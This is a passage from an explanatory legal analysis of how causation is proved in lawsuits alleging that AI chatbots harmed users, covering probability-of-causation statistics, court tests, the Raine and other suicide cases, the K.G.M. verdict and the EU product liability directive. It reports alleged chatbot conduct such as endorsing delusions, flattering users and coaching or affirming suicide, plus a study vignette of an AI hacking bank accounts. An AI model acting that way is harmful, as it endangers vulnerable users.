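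If the chatbot keeps more than 5 users in 100,000 out of hospital, then it more likely than not caused any given admission among heavy users, even though the risk ratio is still 1.5. A developer that proves its product prevents many relapses therefore strengthens the claimant's case on causation. The claimant would have trouble relying on the top of the range, though, because a probability of 1 would require the chatbot to prevent every relapse that would otherwise have occurred, which is hard to believe.

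Researchers with both trial data and ordinary records can partly test the no-prevention assumption. If the chatbot never protects anyone, the admission rate among users and non-users combined must lie between the rate if everyone used it and the rate if nobody did. A rate outside those limits would disprove the assumption, provided the trial and the records covered the same kind of people, but a rate within them wouldn't prove it.

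Alexis Hannart, Pearl and colleagues applied the same theory to weather events in 2016. Climate scientists' fraction of attributable risk equals the probability of necessity if there is no confounding and warming never prevents such an event. The theory also defines the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that the exposure would have produced the harm in a case where both were absent. For a heatwave with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 now and 1 in 500 without warming, the probability of necessity is 80 per cent and the probability of sufficiency is 0.8 per cent. Warming was probably necessary for that heatwave, but in most years it isn't enough to produce one. For the invented chatbot, the probability of necessity is at least one third and the probability of sufficiency, with no prevention, is about 1 in 10,000. Even if the developer can truthfully say that its product hardly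 ever makes a healthy person ill, that would not answer the man's claim.

Lloyd and Shepherd accept less than a doubling of risk. The last of their five steps for proving causation in injury law requires only that the harm be more probable with the cause than without it, so any risk ratio above 1 would do. Their other steps rely on well-understood physics to connect emissions to the damage. A claimant against a chatbot developer has no equivalent, so a risk ratio of 1.5 would show only that the probability that the chatbot caused the harm is at least one third.

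### When he differs from the people in the study

Even the minimum of one third depends on conditions that Dawid and colleagues consider very strong. The study must be free of confounding, and the man must be comparable to the people in it. The investigator must also know enough about him that his decision to use the chatbot reveals nothing more about his risk. Their example is Ann, who takes an aspirin for a headache. If she takes aspirin only when she feels especially bad, taking one is evidence that her headache is bad, and the average results of a trial no longer describe her. A perfect randomised trial would not fix this, because Ann wasn't assigned her aspirin at random.

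Suppose some of the heavy users turned to the chatbot because they were already becoming ill, so that heavy users would have had 25 admissions per 100,000 without it, instead of 20. Then only 5 of the 30 admissions are extra, and the minimum falls from one third to one sixth. If heavy users would have had 30 admissions anyway, the minimum falls to zero.

A trial can also understate the strength of an individual case when people choose their own exposure. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a painkiller. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who received the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't, so the excess fraction is only 12.5 per cent. In everyday use, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who went without it. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none of them had taken the drug. The people who went without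 it account for all 28 of those deaths, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug must have killed both users who died. The numbers are contrived, but they show why a developer's trial of a random group of users can't by itself defeat a claim by someone who chose to use the product heavily.

Chance adds more uncertainty. If the invented study followed 100,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent range for the risk ratio would run from 0.85 to 2.6, and the minimum probability would range from zero to 62 per cent. With a million people in each group, the ratio would lie between about 1.25 and 1.8, and the minimum between 20 and 44 per cent. Large drug studies can support a higher minimum. Dawid and colleagues discuss benfluorex, a French diabetes drug that damaged heart valves. A study of over a million diabetic patients found a risk ratio of 3.1, with a range of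 2.4 to 4.0. If the ratio were free of confounding, the minimum would be 68 per cent, or 58 per cent at the bottom of the range. However, the study adjusted fairly crudely for other differences between the groups.

The exposure may be in doubt if the logs have disappeared. In that case, Dawid and colleagues multiply the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure happened, given the harm. If there is a 75 per cent chance that the man was a heavy user, his range of one third to one for the probability of causation becomes one quarter to three quarters.

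### Which group to compare him with

The two sides can change the answer by changing the comparison. Each row below uses the same 30 admissions per 100,000 heavy users.

| Comparison group | Admissions per 100,000 | Risk ratio | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general population | 12 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Comparable non-users | 20 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Equally heavy users of a safer chatbot | 24 | 1.25 | 20% |

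A claimant who relied on the top row would clear the doubling threshold, but only because the general population sleeps better and has less mental illness than heavy users. A competent opponent would expose this confounding. The other two rows are both legitimate, since the right baseline depends on whether the claim is about the chatbot's existence or its design. A developer facing a claim about design can fairly insist on the row with the lowest excess fraction.

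Courts sometimes choose the comparison on policy grounds. When American governments sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could have argued that smoking saves money because smokers die younger. Dawid and colleagues report that courts have usually refused to hear this defence. The courts instead compare the real world with an imaginary one in which people smoke less and are healthier, but live just as long as they do now. Researchers could not observe that world. The courts chose it because counting the savings from early deaths would reward the companies for shortening lives.

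### Facts about the man himself

The man had a psychotic episode at 24, and a developer will say that this makes the chatbot a less likely cause. Whether that is true depends on how the chatbot and his vulnerability combine. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 heavy users have had an earlier episode, and that 6 of those 1,000 would go into hospital each year without the chatbot. Each row below is consistent with the overall rates of 30 and 20.

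| Effect on people with an earlier episode | Admissions among the 1,000 with the chatbot | Without it | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same small added risk as everyone else | 6.1 | 6 | 2% |
| The same 1.5-fold increase as everyone else | 9 | 6 | 33% |
| A doubled risk | 12 | 6 | 50% |

The case reports and hospital records mostly describe chatbots worsening existing symptoms, which makes the top row look the least likely. But they have no comparison groups, so they can't show which of the other rows is closer to the truth. Even a doubled risk gives a probability of exactly 50 per cent that the chatbot caused the harm in a given case, which falls just short of "more likely than not".

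Measuring such characteristics in a study narrows the possible range, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the range further using incomplete knowledge of how the causes are connected. Facts that no study has measured also matter. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, argues that courts should weigh the statistical minimum alongside all the other evidence rather than let it override that evidence.

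The investigator can weigh the evidence using Bayes' rule. He starts with the odds that the chatbot was necessary and multiplies them by how many times as common a piece of evidence is in cases where the chatbot was necessary as in cases where it wasn't. A probability of one third means odds of 1 to 2. Suppose the user's log shows the chatbot introducing new details of the plot, and such logs are three times as common in cases where the chatbot was necessary. The odds become 3 to 2, or 60 per cent. Suppose the user also doubled his cannabis use that month, and this is half as common in those cases. The odds become 3 to 4, or 43 per cent.

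These multipliers are guesses, and an expert for either side could choose others. Some facts have a clearer effect, such as texts about the neighbours from before he first opened the chatbot, which would reduce the probability that the chatbot started the delusion to almost zero. Multiplying is also wrong when two facts overlap. Long sessions at night and lost sleep are partly the same evidence, so an expert who counts both in full will exaggerate their combined effect.

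*Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* proposes a more formal procedure for workers. Experts first check that the exposure can cause the disease, then estimate the risk, divide it among the worker's exposures, and compare the result with the legal standard. Some compensation schemes already calculate a probability of causation for each claim. South Korea has done this for radiation-related cancers since 2005 (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*).

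One way to divide the risk is the Shapley value, which averages how much each factor adds across every order in which the factors can be counted. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 men like him relapse with neither cannabis nor the chatbot, 15 with only the chatbot, 20 with only cannabis and 40 with both. The chatbot adds 5 if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, an average of 12.5, so its share of the 40 is 31 per cent. Cannabis's share is 44 per cent, and the remaining 25 per cent is the risk that exists without either.

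These shares add up to 100 per cent, but they don't answer the but-for question. Removing only the chatbot would cut the relapses from 40 to 20, so its excess fraction is 50 per cent. Removing only cannabis would cut them to 15, so its excess fraction is 62.5 per cent. The two fractions add up to more than 100 per cent because some men relapse only if they use both. Evidence that cannabis was the bigger cause therefore doesn't show that the man would have relapsed without the chatbot.

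### How physicians rule causes in and out

In court, a doctor often makes the case for specific causation. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025), written for American judges, describes a method that lawyers call differential diagnosis. The doctor first rules in every scientifically plausible cause of the injury, then rules out the least plausible until the most likely one remains. Physicians use the same term for the list of diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms, and they don't use the courts' other name for the legal method, "differential etiology". A doctor treating the man needs to know whether he is psychotic and which drug will help, and can often treat him without deciding what set off the relapse.

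Ruling out other causes can raise the probability when tests are available. Suppose that 12 of the 20 admissions expected without the chatbot come from drugs or physical illnesses that a hospital can detect, and that none of the 10 extra patients has any of these. For a patient whose tests are all clear, 8 expected admissions and 10 extra ones remain, so the excess fraction rises from 33 to 56 per cent. Even ruling out every known alternative wouldn't raise it to 100 per cent, because some relapses have no cause that anyone can identify.

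In *Wilson v. Taser International* (2008), an American appeals court accepted that a medical expert need not rule out every possible alternative cause of an injury. But a judge can exclude the expert's opinion if the defendant points to another likely cause and the expert can't reasonably explain why the defendant's product still contributed to the injury. The doctor in that case had not tested the claimant for osteoporosis, which might have explained the injury.

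A psychiatrist testifying for the invented man would first have to rule the chatbot in, which is easier if the claim is only that it worsened his delusions. She would then have to deal with his earlier episode, his cannabis use and his poor sleep. No test can rule any of them out, and they may all have contributed. She would do best to show from the log and the medical notes what changed in those ten weeks. He had lived with cannabis and poor sleep for years without a relapse, so if neither had worsened before he began using the chatbot heavily, they would be less convincing as explanations for why he relapsed then. The developer's psychiatrist could reply that relapses also happen after years of stability with no new cause, and the 20 admissions among non-users would support him.

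## How courts decide causation in AI cases

After hearing both psychiatrists in the invented man's case, the jury still needs to know what the law counts as a cause. Courts use several tests, most of which exist because the but-for test gives absurd or unfair answers in some cases.

### Four tests

Courts usually start with the but-for test, but it fails when two AI systems each wrongly flag a woman for fraud and the lender would have rejected her on either flag alone.

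American courts developed the substantial-factor test for cases in which another cause would have done the same harm alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a locomotive may have merged with another fire before it reached the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have done the same damage. The test is weak because nobody has defined how much is substantial. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, has dropped the phrase from its current summary of injury law.

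California still uses the substantial factor test. Its standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave that sentence out when independent causes could each have produced the harm. In an ordinary California case, the test therefore includes the but-for test, so the man in the hypothetical could still lose if he would have relapsed that week anyway.

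British courts use material contribution for harms that build up from several sources. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease from silica dust. Some came from a machine for which his employer was not at fault, and some from grinders whose extraction system the employer had neglected. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the grinders. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had materially contributed to the disease. The invented man's lawyer could argue that a delusion builds up in the same way, with each endorsement adding to the last, but would lack two points that everyone in *Bonnington* accepted, that silica dust causes the disease and that more dust makes it worse. Nobody has established either point for chatbots and psychosis.

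The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Either fraud flag, together with the lender's policy of rejecting anyone with a flag, was sufficient for the woman's rejection. Neither set would be sufficient without its flag, so both flags are causes. Under the same test, only the coding agent that deleted the database at 2:00 caused the loss. The database no longer existed when the other agent tried to delete it at 2:05, so the second agent's set of conditions was never complete.

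Wright's test is the best of the four at sorting out known causes, but it requires knowing which conditions are enough to produce the harm. Experts can list those conditions for a deleted database but not for a psychiatric relapse.

### Foreseeability, suicide and misuse

Liability requires more than passing a causal test. The harm must usually be of a kind the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, and no superseding cause can have intervened. A superseding cause is a later act or event so independent or unexpected that the law no longer holds the earlier wrongdoer responsible.

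Judges long treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a man injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railway's negligence, was the proximate cause of his death. Courts have since made exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to commit suicide. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide. The House of Lords went further in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), holding an employer liable for the suicide of a worker who had become severely depressed after an accident at its factory.

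Hospitals and psychiatrists can also be liable because they have a duty to protect patients in their care. The California Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to church counsellors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A chatbot developer could argue that its product is more like a pastor than a psychiatrist. That argument is weaker if the chatbot encouraged the suicide, because *Nally* concerned a duty to prevent suicide.

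Evidence that helps a family on foreseeability can hurt it on the but-for test. When Zane Shamblin, aged 23, told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, it replied "rest easy" and "you did good", according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). His death was plainly foreseeable by then. But the more settled his decision was, the harder it is to show that a different reply at that moment would have saved him. His family has a stronger causal argument if it relies on the conversations as a whole instead of the last reply.

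Crimes by users raise the same issue of foreseeability. OpenAI is defending three federal suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). That defence is reasonable if the gunman could have found the same facts in a library, but it does not address an allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him.

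Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Her estate is suing OpenAI in state court, and his is suing in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one. Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" about whether the state case would resolve the federal one, Courthouse News reported. The two courts could reach different verdicts on the same conversations, because his estate must overcome the argument that his suicide broke the causal chain, while hers must overcome the argument that the killing did.

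Misuse by the user defeats a product claim only if it was unforeseeable. California's standard jury instruction requires the misuse to be so extraordinary that jurors should treat it as the sole cause of the harm. The *Special Verdict Form* prepared for *Huang v. Tesla*, a suit over a driver's death that settled before trial, covered cars "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". In the invented case, the man's four hours of chatbot use a night may be unwise, but the developer could see in its logs that people use it that much.

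### Which experts the jury may hear

Jurors hear an expert on causation only if the judge allows it, and federal judges decide this under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the current text, set out in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, the side calling an expert must show the judge it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Before the 2023 amendment, some judges admitted doubtful experts and left jurors to decide how much weight to give them. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's reporter, explains that the amendment rejects this practice.

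The invented man's case could end under Rule 702 before it reaches a jury. His psychiatrist would have to rule the chatbot in as a possible cause, and a federal judge might decide that case reports without comparison groups are too weak a basis for that. If the judge excluded her testimony and the man had no other expert on causation, the developer would probably win without a trial.

He might do better in a Californian state court, where Rule 702 does not apply. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court set out the state's approach in *Social Media Cases* (2025), a ruling on experts in lawsuits by young social media users. She relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, in which a son blamed diesel exhaust at work for his father's lymphoma. One expert estimated that the exposure caused between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people. Because cancer is so common, that increase falls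 far short of the doubled risk that some courts look for, and no study had linked diesel exhaust to that lymphoma. The trial judge excluded the expert, but the appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose just because the research is unfinished.

California judges do exclude some experts. In the *Onglyza* litigation, an expert relied on one trial to conclude that a diabetes drug caused heart failure, although the trial's researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive. He admitted that it "could have been chance", and he ignored studies of patients that had found no link. The appeals court upheld his exclusion. The hypothetical man's psychiatrist should therefore discuss the evidence against her opinion, including the trials that found little or no effect on emotional health.

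The companies in the social media cases objected to all 11 of the claimants' experts on general causation, but Kuhl let ten testify, according to Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. In parallel federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media is not harmful to children (Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026)). The law firm Hollingsworth LLP uses the same litigation to argue, in *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), that some courts still leave jurors to decide whether expert testimony is reliable. Hollingsworth defends companies, so its clients would benefit from stricter judges.

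### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in 2025 at age 16. His family alleges that ChatGPT coached him in a method and offered to help him write a suicide note. The family's lawsuit, filed that August, claims wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

OpenAI replied in November that a full reading of Raine's chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, the company said Raine had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him, who ignored him. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay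 Edelson, answered that the company was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

His earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's main evidence on the but-for test, because they make it more plausible that he would have died even without ChatGPT. But they do not show that he would have, and a defendant is not excused because the person it harmed was vulnerable. To the extent that he disclosed these thoughts to the chatbot, they also help the family argue that the harm was foreseeable.

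The referrals are good evidence that ChatGPT often responded properly, and jurors may think that a boy who rejected help 100 times would have rejected it again. But its other replies could still have been harmful, and nobody can tell whether 100 referrals is a high or low rate without knowing the total number of conversations about suicide. The referrals also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable.

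If people around Raine did ignore him, their failure may have been another but-for cause of his death, but a death can legally have several. The argument about terms of use depends on whether OpenAI could have expected a suicidal teenager to break them. It probably could, since the terms were there to prevent uses that people might otherwise attempt.

### The coordinated cases and the state suits

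*Raine* is now part of a group of cases in San Francisco Superior Court. In February 2026, the court ordered that 12 suits against OpenAI be coordinated (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The claimants' lawyers described eight cases in their request, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By December, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused any of the harms, or to have set a firm trial date.

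OpenAI and the families are still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the families lose their strict liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They would have to prove causation either way. But instead of considering what would have happened if ChatGPT had a safer design, the court might consider what would have happened if OpenAI had taken reasonable care, for example by testing the model for longer before releasing it.

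An earlier case did not reach a finding on causation. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue, including wrongful death, and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. When deciding whether claims can continue, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a remedy. The ruling therefore means that a chatbot's role in a suicide can be the basis of a valid legal claim, but it did not establish that Character.AI caused Setzer's death. The parties agreed to settle in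 January 2026, so no jury will decide whether it did.

State governments have found a way to sue without proving what caused any one death. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The complaints also cite suicides, violence and delusions. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by proving that a company misled the public, and the harms serve mainly as evidence that the safety claims were false. This avoids the hardest step in *Raine* but would leave it unresolved, so a state could win a large penalty without establishing that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

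### The K.G.M. verdict

The closest thing to a chatbot case tested in court is a case about social media. K.G.M. (Kaley), a 20-year-old Californian, began using YouTube at six and later Instagram. She argued that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her and worsened her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

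In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Kuhl refused both companies' request to decide the case without a jury, holding that jurors had to resolve the dispute about causation. For the claim that Meta gave no warning, K.G.M. needed evidence that a warning would have made a difference. Her mother testified that she had learned of the dangers only from a television programme, and that if she had known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". Kuhl thought this was enough for a jury to consider. Her mother's testimony is weak evidence of what would have happened, because a parent in her position would naturally believe it and nobody can check it.

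Jurors in Los Angeles Superior Court answered seven questions about each company, Meta and YouTube. The court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta includes "Was Meta's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?", where the negligence concerned the design or operation of Instagram. A later question applies the same test to Meta's failure to warn. The jurors answered yes to both, and they gave the same answers on the court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube about that platform's design or operation and the lack of warnings.

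Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, report that K.G.M. had to prove that social media was a substantial factor in her struggles. A substantial factor is a kind of cause, but it need not be the only or main cause. The article makes the test sound weaker than it is by saying that she did not have to prove that social media caused her struggles.

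Meta and YouTube blamed the plaintiff's mental health problems on other causes. *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health* (Yuan, 2026) lists divorce and verbal abuse in her family, conflicts with relatives, trouble at school and social struggles. The companies also stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). This would be stronger evidence if the therapist had asked about social media and ruled it out. YouTube added that she had watched its short videos, which use infinite scroll, for about a minute a day on average. That is a good argument against blaming infinite scroll, but she also blamed autoplay.

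According to the claimant's lawyers, ten of the 12 jurors sided with her; California requires only nine in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent and YouTube 30 per cent.

The *Verdict Form* on damages lists only Meta and YouTube and requires their shares to add up to 100 per cent. It has no line for her family, her school, Snap or TikTok, so the 70/30 split does not mean that Meta caused 70 per cent of her depression. A juror who thought her home life caused most of the harm could still have voted for 70/30.

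In June 2026, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that the design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Both companies said they would appeal. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Kuhl had told jurors to disregard that content. Separating design from content is difficult in practice, because infinite scroll would hold little attention without something to watch. A chatbot case may avoid this problem, because the developer's own system writes the replies.

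*What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that claimants should have to identify a specific design choice and connect it to the injury. The argument has merit because the verdict forms refer to "design or operation" as a whole, so Meta cannot tell whether jurors blamed autoplay, notifications or something else, or which feature to change. The invented man would benefit from equally broad wording, because he could win without proving whether the week-six update or the week-nine reply caused the harm.

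### What a verdict establishes

The verdict for K.G.M. means that enough jurors, on the evidence they heard, thought it more likely than not that the companies' negligence contributed substantially to her harm. It settles her dispute with them unless a higher court overturns it. It does not establish that social media causes depression in general. Judge Kuhl wrote that a judge admitting experts "does not resolve scientific controversies", and jurors don't give reasons that a scientist could check. Her later ruling doesn't independently confirm the jury's finding either, because she asked only whether the evidence could support the verdict, not whether she would have reached it herself. Another jury could hear the same experts in one of the thousands of similar cases and find for the companies.

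The percentages from different trials are not comparable. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the case about George McGee's crash in Key Largo, jurors could assign blame to McGee even though he had already settled with the claimants. They put 67 per cent on him and 33 per cent on Tesla. Compensation came to about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Meta's 70 per cent, by contrast, was a share of blame divided only between two companies. If the K.G.M. verdict form had included her family, Meta's figure might well have been lower than Tesla's.

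The 33 per cent is Tesla's share of the blame, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that a defect contributed substantially to the harm and that the harm would not have happened but for the defect. Jurors who followed it must have thought it more likely than not that the crash required both Tesla's defect and McGee's inattention, and then divided the blame between Tesla and McGee. The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla, which blames McGee alone, has appealed.

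### How ordinary people assign cause to AI

Jurors bring their own ideas about causes to these tests. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked 50 British and American adults to read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the system's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42.

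In a follow-up with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado changed how much the system decided for itself.

| What the AI system decided | Causal rating of the AI | Causal rating of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack the accounts | 62 | 82 |
| The method: the user asked only for money | 80 | 51 |
| The method and the goal | 78 | 48 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought that removing the user or removing the AI would have been about equally likely to prevent the loss, but they rated the user as much more of a cause than the AI. They were therefore judging causation by more than the but-for test, probably also by who was in control. This matters most under the substantial-factor test, because jurors decide what counts as substantial.

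In other versions of the story, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, and participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing. When the story included the system's developer, participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. That could help a claimant like the invented man, since the developer would be the defendant. But all the stories were about theft, and the claimant would be both the user and the victim.

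In a real trial, jurors cannot assign fault to the AI system because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign that fault. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

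About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI. In 27 to 73 per cent of the responses that blamed it, depending on the method of calculation, some of this blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. When participants then learned how their percentages would affect compensation, few changed their answers enough to alter who had to pay.

Neither experiment is a good guide to how often a real jury would do this. Participants read short descriptions of what each party had done, which the two sides in a trial would dispute. They heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. Still, the effect could cost a claimant a lot of money. Suppose the invented man's losses are $1 million, and jurors privately put 45 per cent of the fault on the developer, 25 per cent on him and 30 per cent on the chatbot. His compensation depends on where the chatbot's 30 per cent goes.

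| Where the chatbot's 30 per cent goes | His share of the fault | Award in California | Award in a state that pays nothing at 50 per cent fault or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the developer | 25% | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Half to each | 40% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| All to him | 55% | $450,000 | Nothing |

In a few states, a claimant who bears any fault recovers nothing, so he would lose in every row.

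## Who bears the burden when the cause cannot be proved

Jurors divide fault only after a claimant has proved causation. If the evidence leaves them undecided about causation, the side with the burden of proof loses, which in most injury claims is the claimant.

The burden of proof could decide the invented man's case. The invented study of heavy chatbot users puts the probability that the chatbot caused his admission to hospital somewhere between one third and one. Neither he nor the developer can show from this range whether the probability is above or below 50 per cent, so whichever of them bears the burden loses.

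Claimants usually have to prove causation, which is especially hard in AI cases because the developer holds the model and most of the logs. Legislators and judges have developed several ways to help claimants who cannot get the evidence or whose evidence will never be good enough.

### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. The harm can be death, injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property or the loss of personal data.

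The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But once he has sued and presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The company can also request evidence, so a chatbot developer could seek a claimant's medical notes.

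The court must also presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
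| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these by producing evidence that the product was safe or that something else caused the harm.

If a developer withholds its logs, the court therefore presumes that its product was defective, but not that the defect caused the harm. For that second presumption, the claimant must rely on one of the last two rows of the table. The duty to disclose also covers only evidence that the company has. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing to hand over, so the rule could benefit companies that keep fewer records.

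The last row matters most for AI, and its effect depends largely on what "likely" means. If it means more than 50 per cent, the presumption adds little where courts already use that standard. It would add more in Germany, where a civil judge ordinarily must be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

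### The invented man's claim under the directive

Suppose the invented man lives in Germany and his chatbot falls under the new rules. His hospital notes and a screenshot of the week-nine reply would probably make his claim plausible, so the court could order the developer to disclose his chat log, the model version and its instructions.

He would then have to prove a defect. In the reruns, a later version endorsed his delusion much less often, which helps his case. But under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one came out later. He would also have to argue that people are entitled to expect a chatbot not to confirm a delusion, and that the developer could foresee someone using it for four hours a night.

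Even if he succeeds, the court presumes causation only when a psychotic relapse is the kind of harm the defect typically causes. The case then depends again on general causation, and his stronger claim there is that the chatbot worsened his delusions.

Otherwise he could rely on the excessive difficulty of proving causation. Proof is difficult because nobody can rerun his ten weeks with a different chatbot, but he must still show that a causal link is likely. If "likely" means more than half, a probability of one third would not be enough. A log showing that the chatbot added new details to the plot might be enough, because such a log raised the probability to 60 per cent in the earlier invented calculation.

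The developer could respond with text messages about the neighbours from before he opened the chatbot. It could also argue that his cannabis use was his own fault, which may reduce or eliminate his compensation. It could not reduce the award by blaming a third party, such as a dealer who sold him unusually strong cannabis. The developer could also claim that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, but that would be hard to argue after the publicity about GPT-4o's flattery in 2025.

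### When and where the new rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December, and the old rules covered those placed on the market before 9 December, so neither would have applied to a product placed on the market that day. A correction published in May 2026 fixed this.

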